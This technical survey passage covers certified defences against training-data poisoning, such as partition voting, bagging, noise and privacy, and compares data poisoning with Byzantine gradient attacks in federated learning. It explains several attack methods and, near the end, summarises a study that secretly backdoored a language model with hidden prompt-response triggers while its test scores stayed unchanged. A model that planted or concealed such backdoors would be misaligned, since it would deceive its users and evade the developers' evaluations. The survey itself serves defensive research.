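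But models that share a part don't always agree. Changing a cat vote to dog narrows the gap by two, changing a frog vote to dog narrows it by one, and a vote already cast for dog can't narrow it further. Suppose that even in the most vulnerable parts, only 27 of the 32 models vote for cat, two for frog and three for dog. One change then narrows the gap by at most 2 × 27 + 2 = 56, so the certificate covers nine changes instead of eight. To find the certificate, the defender ranks the parts by how much poison in each could narrow the gap, then adds up the largest figures until the total exceeds the gap.

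On CIFAR-10 with these settings, Wang and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a budget of ten from 46.4% to 50.3%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the defender had to train 32 times as many models. At a budget of 20, the gain was only 0.6 points. When an image has a certificate that large, nearly all the models vote for the winning class. Many parts therefore go only to models that vote for it, and the old assumption was right for those parts.

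*Run-Off Election* (2023) uses the votes for frog by holding two rounds. The first picks the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If five of the six frog models score cat above dog, the second round ends 35 to 15, a gap of 20. If cat wins ties, an attacker who turns cat votes into dog votes now fails with up to ten changes, compared with eight in a single round.

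The certificate also has to consider other ways an attacker could win. An attacker could eliminate cat in the first round by pushing both dog and frog above it, which takes 14 changes here. Or frog could overtake dog in the first round and then beat cat in the second, which takes 16 changes if ten of the 14 dog models prefer cat to frog. The certificate follows from the attack that needs the fewest changes, so in this example it is ten.

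The second round requires no extra training, and with Deep Partition Aggregation it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to three points. With 50 parts and budgets of 15 or more, this combination did better than Finite Aggregation did with 32 times as much training. At small budgets it sometimes did slightly worse, because the models it adds in the second round are the ones that misclassified the image in the first.

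A bigger improvement in the same experiments came from training 32 models on each part instead of one, using different random seeds, and averaging their scores to produce a single vote. With a run-off, this certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 20, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with the same amount of training. The run-off contributed at most 3.7 points. The 47.6% is surprisingly high, because the figure with 16 models per vote was 27.5%, and on traffic signs, going from 16 to 32 hardly made a difference. Averaging alone seems unlikely to explain such a jump.

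### Drawing the training data at random

Jia and colleagues used random subsets instead of fixed parts. Each model trains on k examples drawn at random from the n available, and the same example can be drawn more than once. This method is called bagging, and statisticians have used it since the 1990s to make predictions more stable.

If the attacker has replaced m examples, a subset avoids all of them with probability (1 − m/n)ᵏ. The probability that it contains at least one is therefore

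q = 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

A subset without poison produces the same model as before the attack. If a fraction q of the subsets contain poison, the winner's share of the votes can fall by at most q and a rival's can rise by at most q, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2q. For example, if each MNIST model trains on 100 of the 60,000 digits, and the winner has 80% of the votes to the runner-up's 10%, the 70-point lead keeps the answer safe against up to 257 replaced examples. Larger subsets would give more accurate models, but each subset would be more likely to contain poison.

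These shares refer to all possible subsets, which are too many to try, so the defender trains perhaps 1,000 models and estimates the shares with a statistical confidence interval. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues object that a 0.1% chance of error for a test set of fixed size doesn't hold for a service that answers an unlimited number of questions. They also compared published results on CIFAR-10, where Deep Partition Aggregation certified over 46% of images at a budget of ten and about 34% at a budget of 20, while random subsets certified less than 40% and less than 25%. The comparison slightly favours Deep Partition Aggregation, because the certificates for random subsets covered a somewhat wider range of attacks.

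### Noise, and a guessing game

Besides leaving out most of the data, a defender can hide an attacker's changes by adding random noise. The defender makes many noisy copies of the training set, trains a model on each and takes the models' most common answer. Researchers first developed this method, called randomised smoothing, to defend against evasion by adding noise to the input of a trained model.

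The proof imagines someone who receives one noisy training set and has to guess whether it started out as the honest data or the poisoned data. With enough noise, even the best method of guessing does little better than chance. One method is to train a model on the noisy set and use it to classify a photograph, guessing "honest" if the result is "cat" and "poisoned" otherwise. If no method can distinguish the two cases well, the models must classify the photograph as "cat" about equally often in both. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem from 1933, shows that the best method is to compare how likely the noisy data would be in each case and base the guess on the ratio.

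Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the noise flips each label with probability 10%. The attacker has changed one label from cat to dog. After the noise, that label is "dog" 10% of the time if the data is honest and 90% of the time if it is poisoned. The other labels have the same probabilities in both cases, so no noisy data set is more than nine times as likely under poisoning. If models trained on noisy honest data call a photograph a dog 1% of the time, one changed label can raise this to at most 9%. With two changed labels the factor is 81, and the resulting limit of 81% no longer rules out a majority for dog. A flip rate of 40% reduces the factor to 1.5 per label, so five changed labels can raise 1% to at most 7.6%, but models trained on such unreliable labels would rarely agree 99% of the time.

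In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues defended against label-flipping attacks by adding random noise to the training labels. To avoid training thousands of models, they used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the effect of the noise directly. Levine and Feizi report that this method's accuracy on MNIST was below 60% even without an attack, and that it couldn't certify most test images against 200 changed labels. Their own method for label flips, which divides up the labels instead of adding noise, certified half the images against 645 changed labels.

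RAB, a defence by Weber and colleagues, adds noise from a normal distribution to the pixels of every training image and of the test image. With two classes, if the winning answer has a share p of the votes, it is safe as long as

total change < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a probability of p, such as 2.33 for 99%. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel in the training set and the test image, so the budget is small. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate that Weber and colleagues reported on 13,007 images of 1s and 7s was two pixels.

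BagFlip, from 2022, takes random subsets of the training data and adds noise by randomly replacing some of the pixel values and labels in them. Its certificates hold if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of values in each poisoned example, however large the changes are.

### Privacy as a defence

A hospital that publishes a model may want to be sure that nobody can use it to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Differential privacy turns this aim into an exact condition. A randomised training procedure is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any possible result,

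P(result from D) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that one patient's record hardly affects the outcome, and the same is true of one poisoned example. The outcome in the formula can be "the model calls this photograph a cat", so a privacy guarantee is also a certificate against poisoning. Ma and colleagues used this connection in 2019 to bound the damage to a model's overall accuracy, and later researchers used it to certify single predictions. Researchers usually train a model with this guarantee by using the clipping and noise that Hong and colleagues tried as an empirical defence.

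Protection weakens quickly as the attacker changes more examples. The guarantee compares data sets that differ in one example, so a proof for m changes has to go through a chain of m steps, each of which can multiply the probability by e^ε. Ignoring δ, the winner's probability p₁ may fall to e^(−mε)·p₁, while the runner-up's p₂ may rise to e^(mε)·p₂. The winner stays ahead if

m < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε)

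With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, this certifies 14 changes when ε is 0.1 but only one when ε is 1. In the label example, the attacker likewise gains a factor of nine with each label changed. The δ term also accumulates along the chain and grows faster than m. In a vote among separate models, by contrast, each change reduces the margin by the same two votes.

Going one step at a time is pessimistic because it allows every poisoned example to do the maximum damage in the same direction. Liu and colleagues in 2023 and Saxena and colleagues in 2026 obtained stronger certificates by analysing groups of changes and training over many steps more carefully. The noise still reduces accuracy. Estimating p₁ and p₂ for a photograph also requires training many models, because these probabilities refer to repeated training with fresh noise.

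### One calculation for all of them

Defences based on subsets, label noise, pixel noise and privacy each had their own proofs, and a new combination of noise and attacker needed another. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) derive the certificates from a common calculation. They assume an attacker who can replace up to m training examples but cannot insert or delete any, and they set separate limits on how much the inputs, the labels and the test image can change.

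An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions P and Q are:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(z) · f(P(z)/Q(z))

The sum runs over all outcomes z (for continuous noise it becomes an integral), and f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same. In this setting, P describes the noisy training sets that the poisoned data produces and Q those that the honest data produces. One family, the hockey-stick divergences, has a simple meaning. For β of at least 1,

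H_β = the largest value of P(S) − β·Q(S) for any set of outcomes S

H₁ is the most that poisoning can change the probability of any event. If β = e^ε, H_β is the smallest δ for which the privacy condition holds between these two distributions. Dvijotham and colleagues had shown that the hockey-stick divergences together give the same certificate as the best guesser, so privacy and the guessing game describe the same quantity.

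The difficulty is calculating that quantity when the defender combines random subsets with noise. There are n^k possible draws, which for 100 of 60,000 digits is a number with 478 digits. Rose and Oprea use the fact that f-divergences are convex, so that the divergence for a random mixture of subsets is never more than the average over the individual subsets. For a single subset, all that matters is the number s of poisoned examples in it. This leaves only k + 1 cases:

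τ = Σ P(s) · δ(s), for s from 0 to k

P(s) is the probability of drawing s poisoned examples, and δ(s) is the largest divergence that s of them can cause.

Suppose the attacker has replaced 600 of the 60,000 digits, and each subset contains 100. The probability of drawing at least one poisoned digit is 63%, so plain bagging would need a lead of 127 percentage points, which is impossible. Now suppose the attacker can only alter each digit by a distance of at most 0.5, when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing 25 pixels by 0.1 each would reach this limit. If the defender adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, H₁ for a subset with s poisoned digits is 2Φ(√s/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is 0.38 for one digit and 0.52 for two. The average over all values of s, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.29, so a lead of 58 points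 is enough. The guarantee for plain bagging assumes that a single poisoned digit gives the attacker control of the model trained on that subset, but when noise is added, the model will often give the same answer as it would have without the poisoning.

Rose and Oprea exactly recover the certificates of Jia and colleagues for replaced examples and those of BagFlip, as well as RAB's under RAB's own rules. They can also certify cases that BagFlip can't, such as black-and-white images with ten classes. Their analysis also shows that BagFlip may be safer than its certificate guarantees. The convexity step loses nothing if the noisy data reveals which examples the defender drew, and BagFlip's proof in effect assumes that the learner has this information. BagFlip's learners don't use it, so an attacker may have less influence on them than the proof allows.

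### What the combined defence achieves

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 small networks for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble, with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Their clearest gain was against backdoors in images of 1s and 7s, where the attacker could move each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of 1. The combined method still certified over 45% of test images when 2% of the training images (about 260) were poisoned, while RAB certified almost nothing once that share passed 0.5%.

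RAB needs enough noise to hide all 260 changes at once. The required noise grows with the square root of the number of changes, and a random subset of 100 images contains only two of them on average, so it needs about eleven times less noise. The networks can still learn to recognise digits with this much noise.

The advantage over plain bagging disappears if the attacker can make larger changes. On MNIST, limiting each change to a distance of 1 gave much larger certificates than no limit, but a limit of 2 made almost no difference, because the noise needed to hide changes that large also hides the digits. Gaussian noise generally worked best. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of all the pixel changes and the attacker had poisoned less than about 1.2% of the data.

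Label noise helped only when there were two classes. When the task was to tell 1s from 7s, adding strong noise to both pixels and labels produced some certificates that held for up to 3.5% poisoned data, but on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets it did no better than bagging. Rose and Oprea point out that a model can still recognise a picture when some of its many pixels are wrong, but each picture has only one label. They don't yet have a rule for balancing smaller subsets against more noise. The method also needs thousands of models, which is a far bigger problem for large language models than for the small networks in these tests.

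### Measuring an attack in time

All these certificates cover a limited number of poisoned examples, but nobody knows how many examples an attacker controls in data from the open web. Voting and bagging give each photograph its own certificate, so the defender doesn't have to settle on a budget beforehand, but someone still has to judge whether nine changes is a lot or a little.

In 2023, Wang and Feizi proposed measuring attacks by when they started and how long they lasted. In their Temporal Aggregation, each model trains on data from a different period, and the certificates cover attacks that started too late or were too short to affect the result. Suppose a company trains one model on each of the past 50 months of data, and the vote is again 30 to 14 with ties going to the winner. An attacker who was active in at most eight of those months cannot have changed the answer, however many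 examples they inserted each month. The same is true of an attack that began within the past eight months.

A company may find it easier to limit when poisoning could have happened than how many examples were poisoned. It might know when it opened its service to the public, or how long a compromised account went unnoticed. The dates have to be reliable, because an attacker who can backdate examples can get them into every model's training data. Models trained only on old data may also do badly on current questions, which would narrow the voting margins. An attacker who has been posting poisoned pages since the first month can influence all 50 votes.

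## Whether corrupted data can do what corrupted gradients do, from 2022

A Byzantine worker can send the server any gradient, but an attacker who supplies only data is limited to gradients that some example can produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this limit with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, whatever the data.

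If an attacker who can corrupt only data can do nearly as much harm as one who can corrupt gradients, anyone who trains on data from users needs protection as strong as Krum's or Bulyan's. Otherwise, much of the theory of robust aggregation concerns a kind of attacker that may be very rare in practice.

### The case against the gradient attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, studied availability attacks on federated learning as companies run it in practice. Google's Gboard keyboard, which learns to predict the next word, had about a billion installations. Researchers who published earlier attacks had assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones.

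To send arbitrary gradients, an attacker has to break into each phone and control its software. At about $25 per device, buying even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker could instead rent or build a network of infected phones, but would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much control could earn more by stealing passwords or demanding ransoms. An insider at the app's maker might reach more phones, but would probably also control the server, which no aggregation rule can defend against.

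Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded from surveys and discussions among specialists that a gradient attacker could realistically control up to about 0.01% of participants. They allowed 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the software on participants' phones. They also argued that a data attacker would have to prepare the poison in advance without seeing the model, because anyone who could see it would already have broken in and would do better to send corrupted gradients.

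They simulated these attacks with 1,000 participants training on CIFAR-10. Under plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and gradient attacks by 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. The 82.9% figure is only a rough guide, because 0.01% of 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant. On a set of shopping records, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with data poisoning and to 76.4% with gradient attacks.

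Norm bounding, a defence that takes little computation, kept the loss to one point or less at these shares by having the server clip long updates before averaging. Data poisoning also became nearly harmless when the server limited how many examples each participant could use. In the strongest version of the attack, each CIFAR-10 attacker had 50,000 mislabelled images, while an honest participant had about 50.

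Some federated systems instead connect up to a hundred institutions, such as banks or hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider gradient attacks unlikely in these systems, since the members have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. In their simulations, mislabelled data from a few customers had no effect, even with plain averaging.

Their evidence for norm bounding is stronger than their evidence for plain averaging, which survived largely because the server rarely picked an attacker. If the server picks 50 participants per round and 0.01% are malicious, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200. With 5,000 participants per round, which they say production systems can reach, an attacker takes part in 39% of rounds, and a single enormous update can ruin the model. They also scored each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model that an attacker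 ruined late in training still counted as accurate. A developer could go back to an earlier version, but only after noticing the damage.

### Any gradient, given enough data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, replied that an attacker may not need to break into anything. They were thinking of content moderation and recommendation systems, where honest users disagree and fake accounts are common. Facebook reported removing around six billion fake accounts in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that the company could keep such accounts out.

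The theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues applies to personalised federated learning, in which each user n has a local model θₙ and a shared global model ρ connects them. Training minimises

Σ L(θₙ; Dₙ) + λ · Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

The first sum measures how badly each local model fits its user's data Dₙ. The second, called the regulariser, pulls the local models and the global model together, with a strength set by λ. In each round, the server sends out ρ, and each user updates θₙ and returns the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ). The server then updates ρ using the sum of these gradients.

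The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and an attacker whose gradients converge to a fixed vector. It also requires "local PAC* learning", which means that a user who labels enough examples according to a preferred model will, with high probability, get a local model arbitrarily close to that model, whatever data other users supply. Under these conditions, a gradient attacker can bring the global model to a chosen target if and only if a data attacker can bring it arbitrarily close to that target.

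The proof uses a third kind of attack as an intermediate step, in which the attacker ignores the data and fixes their own local model at a chosen value. Suppose the models have one parameter, λ is ½, and nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1. The attacker wants the global model to be −1. When it is, each honest user sends a gradient of −1 − 1 = −2. These add up to −18, so a gradient attacker sends 18 to cancel them. A model attacker produces the same gradient by fixing their local model at −19, since −1 − (−19) = 18. Because the losses are convex, training ends at the point where the gradients cancel.

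The data attacker then needs examples that teach a learner the value −19. If the task is to predict y from x with the rule y = θx, the examples (1, −19) and (2, −38) both fit that value, and local PAC* learning guarantees that enough such examples will work. The other direction of the theorem is easier, because poisoned data always leads to some local model, and a gradient attacker can send the gradients this model would produce.

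The theorem puts no upper bound on how much data the attacker may need. In linear regression, one example is enough, but with N users its input has to grow in proportion to N and its label in proportion to N². An outlier filter should catch such an example. The attacker can instead use inputs of ordinary size, but then the number of examples grows with N², so a limit on each user's data would be a serious obstacle in a system with millions of users.

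Linear and logistic regression meet the theorem's conditions, but deep networks generally don't. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing its output, so there is no single preferred model to recover. The theory can still apply if all layers except the last are frozen and the attacker can create inputs whose features take any values the attack requires.

### Guessing what the others will send

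The simplest way to control an average of gradients requires knowing everyone else's gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues designed the counter-gradient attack, which estimates their sum from the global model's last update. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the global model has moved from 0.5 to 0.4. The gradients must have added up to 1, so if the attacker sent 3, the others sent −2 in total. The attacker assumes they will send about the same again, and chooses the gradient that should bring the global model closest to the attacker's target. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the global model converges exactly to the target if the losses are smooth and convex and the step size is small enough.

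They tested the attack on MNIST with ten honest users, who had 6,000 digits each. The attacker wanted the global model to label every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. The gradient attack succeeded, and they then got the same result with 2,000 poisoned images, one for every 30 honest ones. They chose images near the boundaries between digits, where labels give the most information about the model. Some of the poisoned images had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version restricted to valid values needed far more images.

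Changing the regulariser gives some protection. With the squared distance, a local model pulls the global model harder the further away it is, so one at −19 can outweigh nine at 1. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest replacing ‖ρ − θₙ‖² with √(1 + ‖ρ − θₙ‖²), which limits each user's pull to λ and makes the global model behave more like a geometric median. In the one-parameter example, it would settle at about 0.89 instead of −1. On MNIST, the counter-gradient attack failed against a closely related regulariser, the plain distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖. The equivalence theorem still holds with these regularisers, but they also weaken the gradient attacker, because the server can ignore any gradient longer than λ.

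This only partly answers Shejwalkar and colleagues. The attacker had fewer images than any honest user, so a limit on data would not have stopped the attack. But one in eleven users was an attacker, about 90 times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. The new regulariser also works much like the norm bounding they recommend.

### Searching for images that imitate a gradient

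The theorem doesn't cover neural networks that train all their layers, so Bouaziz and colleagues studied these by experiment. They borrowed gradient inversion from privacy research, where a spy who intercepts a participant's gradient searches for an image that would produce it, and may recover a private photograph. That search certainly has a solution, because the gradient came from a real image. But a malicious gradient may not correspond to any image, since it has a value for each of the 1.6 million parameters in their main network, about 500 times the number of values in an image.

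At each step, the attacker first decides which gradient to imitate. One option, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of training. Another tries to stall training with an update at right angles to the honest one. The third is A Little Is Enough, for which the attacker adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images to minimise

‖g_p − (g − zσ)‖²

where g_p is the average gradient of the poisoned images. The attacker estimates the mean g and the standard deviation σ of the honest gradients from a separate sample of data, and chooses the z that should shift the server's update furthest. After each adjustment, the attacker clips the pixels to valid values.

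When the attackers sent gradients directly and the server used plain averaging, all three attacks needed only a 1% share to reduce accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. Poisoned images were less effective. At 1% with stochastic gradient descent, the images for the first two attacks slowed training slightly at most, while those for A Little Is Enough made three of the four runs diverge. According to the journal version, earlier data poisoning had either lowered the accuracy of neural networks only slightly or needed at least 80% poison to do more.

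The attack did much less damage under Adam, a popular training method that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Without poison, the network's best accuracy was 67.1%, in epoch 4. Its best was 66.3%, in epoch 6, with 1% of images poisoned using A Little Is Enough, and 61.2%, in epoch 34, with 20% poisoned using gradient ascent. Gradient attackers had destroyed the same network under Adam with a share of 1%, so restricting the attacker to images made a large difference. Bouaziz and colleagues also used Adam to train a small Vision Transformer, a different design of image network. Poisoned images could make it useless, but only at much higher shares.

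They then used MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% malicious inputs. When 5% of the inputs were malicious, the images for A Little Is Enough still reduced accuracy drastically. MultiKrum accepted 91% of them, but almost none of the gradient-ascent images. Acceptance didn't always lead to serious damage, however. The attack was also weaker when the poisoned images had to stay close to real photographs, and the developer could limit the damage by keeping the best version of the network from earlier in training.

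The experiments show that in the worst case, the limits on what an image can do don't protect a neural network from becoming useless. But the attacker saw the current parameters before every step and made new images to suit them, a combination that Shejwalkar and colleagues had dismissed. Someone who posts images on the web before a company collects them can do neither. An image that produces a harmful gradient at one set of parameters may produce a harmless one a thousand steps later, and this attacker can't replace it.

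### Attackers who can only change labels

In some situations, an attacker might see the model but not control the gradients. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, mention collaborative projects that give participants a copy of the model in return for data. They also consider people who can change labels but not images, such as crowd workers or someone who has broken into a labelling tool.

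Their attacker calculates how far a false label on each available image would turn the average gradient away from the honest one. In softmax regression with plain averaging, each label contributes separately to this change, so flipping the labels with the largest effects is the best choice for that step. These flips generally did more damage than the same number of random ones. For a fixed number of flips, the attack was often stronger when the attacker could choose from a larger pool of images. The attackers' gradients were on average within 3% of the length of honest ones, so a limit on length would barely reduce their influence.

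The label attack did almost as much damage as the gradient attack A Little Is Enough on small neural networks protected by the median or the trimmed mean. The comparison may overstate the label attack's relative strength, because El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi fixed the gradient attack at three standard deviations instead of tuning it. Their trimmed mean also discarded only the top and bottom 10% of values, though they tested attacks on up to 45% of the data. The attacker saw the current model and could adjust the attack in every round, as in the experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues.

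### What the attacker loses by committing to a data set

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, compared Byzantine workers with attackers who must choose their data before training. They measured how much the final model can change when one honest example is replaced. A model very sensitive to single examples may do much worse on new data than on its training data. In their analysis, the server averages the n − f gradients that agree most closely.

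Suppose one of three workers is an attacker, and the server averages the two gradients that are closest to each other. The honest workers send 0 and −1, and the attacker chooses data that gives 0.99. The server averages 0 and 0.99, which gives about 0.5. If one of the first worker's ten examples changes and that worker's gradient becomes −0.1, the closest pair is −0.1 and −1, and the average is −0.55. A change to a single honest example can reverse the direction of training because the attacker has made the first worker's gradient almost equally far from the other two.

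A Byzantine worker can move the update further than poisoned data can. Suppose the honest workers send −1 and 1, and no example can produce a gradient outside that range. The attacker sends 2, so the server averages 1 and 2 and gets 1.5. If the attacker notices that an honest gradient has changed slightly, it sends −2 instead, and the average becomes −1.5. The update has moved by 3, compared with about 1.05 for the poisoned data.

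Boudou and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, data poisoning increases this sensitivity by an amount of order f/(n − f). For Byzantine workers the increase is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)), provided they make up a third or more of the total. They also constructed a case in which the gap between training and test loss is larger under a Byzantine attack than under any data poisoning by a factor of order

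(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f))

For 15 workers, this is 2 with five attackers and about 3 with seven. In simulations of this case, Byzantine attacks did more harm than data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. But no one has proved that the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of the workers are attackers.

These results compare performance on training data with performance on new data, so they don't contradict the equivalence theorem, which concerns where an attacker can steer the global model. Boudou and colleagues note that earlier work had found similar guarantees against both kinds of attacker when only the training loss matters. Their Byzantine workers also have two advantages, since they can send impossible values and react to what they see. Bouaziz and colleagues gave their data attacker the second advantage, which may partly explain why it did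 so much damage.

A server might be able to remove both advantages. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let each worker prove its gradient came from a data set it had committed to at the start, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker would then be no more powerful than someone who poisons a fixed data set.

For such an attacker, the amount of poison matters more. Lu, Kamath and Yu found that poisoned data can bring a model to certain target parameters only if its share of the training data exceeds a threshold they can calculate. A threshold is expected because training settles only where the gradients cancel. If the honest gradients at the target add up to a vector of length 100, and no example can produce a gradient longer than 2, the attacker needs at least 50 poisoned examples to cancel them, whereas a Byzantine worker could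 do it with one vector.

Lu and colleagues also describe existing availability attacks as relatively ineffective against modern networks. Poison prepared in advance has worked better for narrower goals. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught a language model secret responses to secret prompts by poisoning less than 0.005% of its training text. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in that text, and the model's scores on standard tests did not fall.

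## Limits on what any defence can promise, from 2018

A certificate proves that a given amount of poison cannot change a model's answer. Theorists have also looked for amounts of poison that would defeat any defence. Kearns and Li's bound is an early example, but their attack requires wrong labels and a distribution of examples that suits it. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and several colleagues dropped both requirements.

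### Making bad luck more likely

What a model learns depends partly on which examples its training data happens to include. Suppose a network classifies basenjis, a rare breed of dog, as foxes unless its training set contains at least one basenji, and 10% of random training sets contain none. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the photographs can raise the chance of failure from 10% to 0.1^0.9, or 12.6%, by sending correctly labelled pictures of other dogs, because only the remaining nine-tenths can then include a basenji.

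*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) studies attacks in which the attacker controls each training example with probability p. The attacker can replace a controlled example with any other correctly labelled one, and knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces the idea to security research from 2014.

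*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) describes a method that works for any bad outcome, even if the attacker doesn't understand why the learner fails. When the attacker's turn comes, they draw an ordinary example at random, simulate the rest of the data, train a model on the result and check whether it fails. If it does, they submit the example. Otherwise they start again with a new one. Suppose the chance of failure is 10%, and half of the possible examples would raise it to 15% while the other half would lower it to 5%. The attacker submits the harmful examples three times as often as the others, which raises the average chance of failure to 12.5%.

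To see how much this achieves over a whole training set, let μ be the chance of failure at the start and cᵢ the chance after i examples. The attacker's method multiplies the usual probability of example i by cᵢ/cᵢ₋₁. In any sequence of examples that ends in failure, the chance goes from μ to 1, so these ratios multiply to 1/μ. An attacker who controlled every example would make each failing sequence 1/μ times as likely, and failure would be certain. An attacker who controls a random share p gets only some of the ratios. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the average of their product is still at least (1/μ)^p. The chance of failure is therefore at least

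μ · (1/μ)^p = μ^(1−p)

No attack can do better than this formula in every case, because in the basenji example the attacker can only leave out basenjis. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) gives the version for an attacker who controls k of m participants and tampers with a share p of each one's data. The exponent becomes 1 − p·k/m. An attacker with full control of two hospitals out of ten raises a 10% chance of failure to about 16%.

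These increases are modest, and the attacker needs many simulated training runs to achieve them, about ten per poisoned example when the chance of failure is 10%. The 2017 paper proved that tampering can't prevent learning if some rule fits all the honest data, for any fixed p below 1 and given enough examples. The tampered examples carry correct labels, so they never contradict the honest ones. An attacker who chooses which examples to replace after seeing them is more dangerous. If basenjis make up less than a share p of the data, this attacker can remove them all.

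### The square root of the data set

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed how much an attacker gains by seeing the whole training set first. If a model fails with probability ε over the random choice of m training examples, this attacker can raise the probability to 1 − γ by replacing at most

√(m · ln(1/(εγ)))

of them, again with correctly labelled examples. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, going from a 1% chance of failure to 99% takes at most 679 replacements, or 1.4% of the data. With a million images it takes about 3,000, or only 0.3%.

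Coin tosses show where the square root comes from. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, and 5,117 or more heads come up about 1% of the time. About 99% of results have at least 4,883 heads. Someone who can turn coins over can therefore get from almost any result to 5,117 heads by turning at most 234 coins. Concentration of measure extends this to any event that depends on many independent draws, including drawing a training set that leads to a bad model.

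The attack can only amplify a failure that sometimes happens by chance, though the chance can be tiny. If the CIFAR-10 model fails once in a million training sets instead of once in a hundred, the number of replacements rises only from 679 to 960. The theorem assumes that training on the same data always gives the same model, and it proves only that the right replacements exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extended the approach to attacks that a computer can find in polynomial time.

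The theorem implies that a learner can withstand 1,000 replacements in a training set of 50,000 examples at least half the time only if it fails on fewer than one in 240 million unpoisoned training sets. A vote among many models might be that reliable on an easy photograph, so the theorem doesn't contradict Levine and Feizi's certificates.

The square root can also help the defender. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a trained language model using s user preferences per round. If an attacker controls m of the preferences in each of b rounds, the probability that the final model changes is at most (2m + 1)·b/√(2πs). With ten rounds, each using a million preferences of which ten are poisoned, this bound is 8.4%.

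### How much poison is lethal

The limits on tampering depend on how often a learner fails by chance, but Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that depends on how hard the task is. For a given photograph, let n be the smallest number of honest examples from which any learner can classify it correctly with some fixed reliability. The conjecture states that an attacker can reduce any learner trained on N examples to guessing by making on the order of N/n insertions and deletions. If a task takes 1,000 examples to learn, a training set of 50,000 would tolerate on the order of 50 changes.

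Wang and colleagues proved matching limits for two simple tasks. In one, the learner can already sort photographs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's name. To name the cats, it has to see a labelled cat, which takes on the order of k examples. The attacker picks one of the k names at random and swaps it with "cat" throughout the data, altering at most about 2N/k labels. The learner then calls cats by the new name, so it is right only when the attacker picked "cat" itself, which happens one time in k. The proof assumes that the learner treats all names alike and has no other way of knowing what a cat is called.

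The other task is pure memorisation of m inputs, where the label of one gives no information about the label of another. The learner needs on the order of m examples to have a good chance of seeing a given input, and the attacker has to change only the roughly N/m copies of that input.

Wang and colleagues also gave a more general argument, which again compares two worlds with different right answers. Suppose an attacker can turn data from one world into data from the other by altering a share δ of the examples. Seeing n honest examples improves a learner's ability to tell the worlds apart by at most nδ, so the learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ honest examples. To make the worlds look the same in a training set of N examples, the attacker needs δN changes.

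But a learner may need far more than 1/δ examples, and then the conjectured formula is too pessimistic. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in one world and 0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Telling the worlds apart with 97% reliability takes about 1,500 clean measurements, so with a million measurements N/n is about 670. But a learner can tell them apart by checking whether most measurements lie above 0.05. If the true average is 0, about 480,000 lie above and 520,000 below, so the attacker has to replace about 20,000 to change the majority. The gap between N/n and the real limit grows without bound as the two averages move closer together. Wang and colleagues' proof for classes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions doesn't rule this out, because it gives only a minimum for n.

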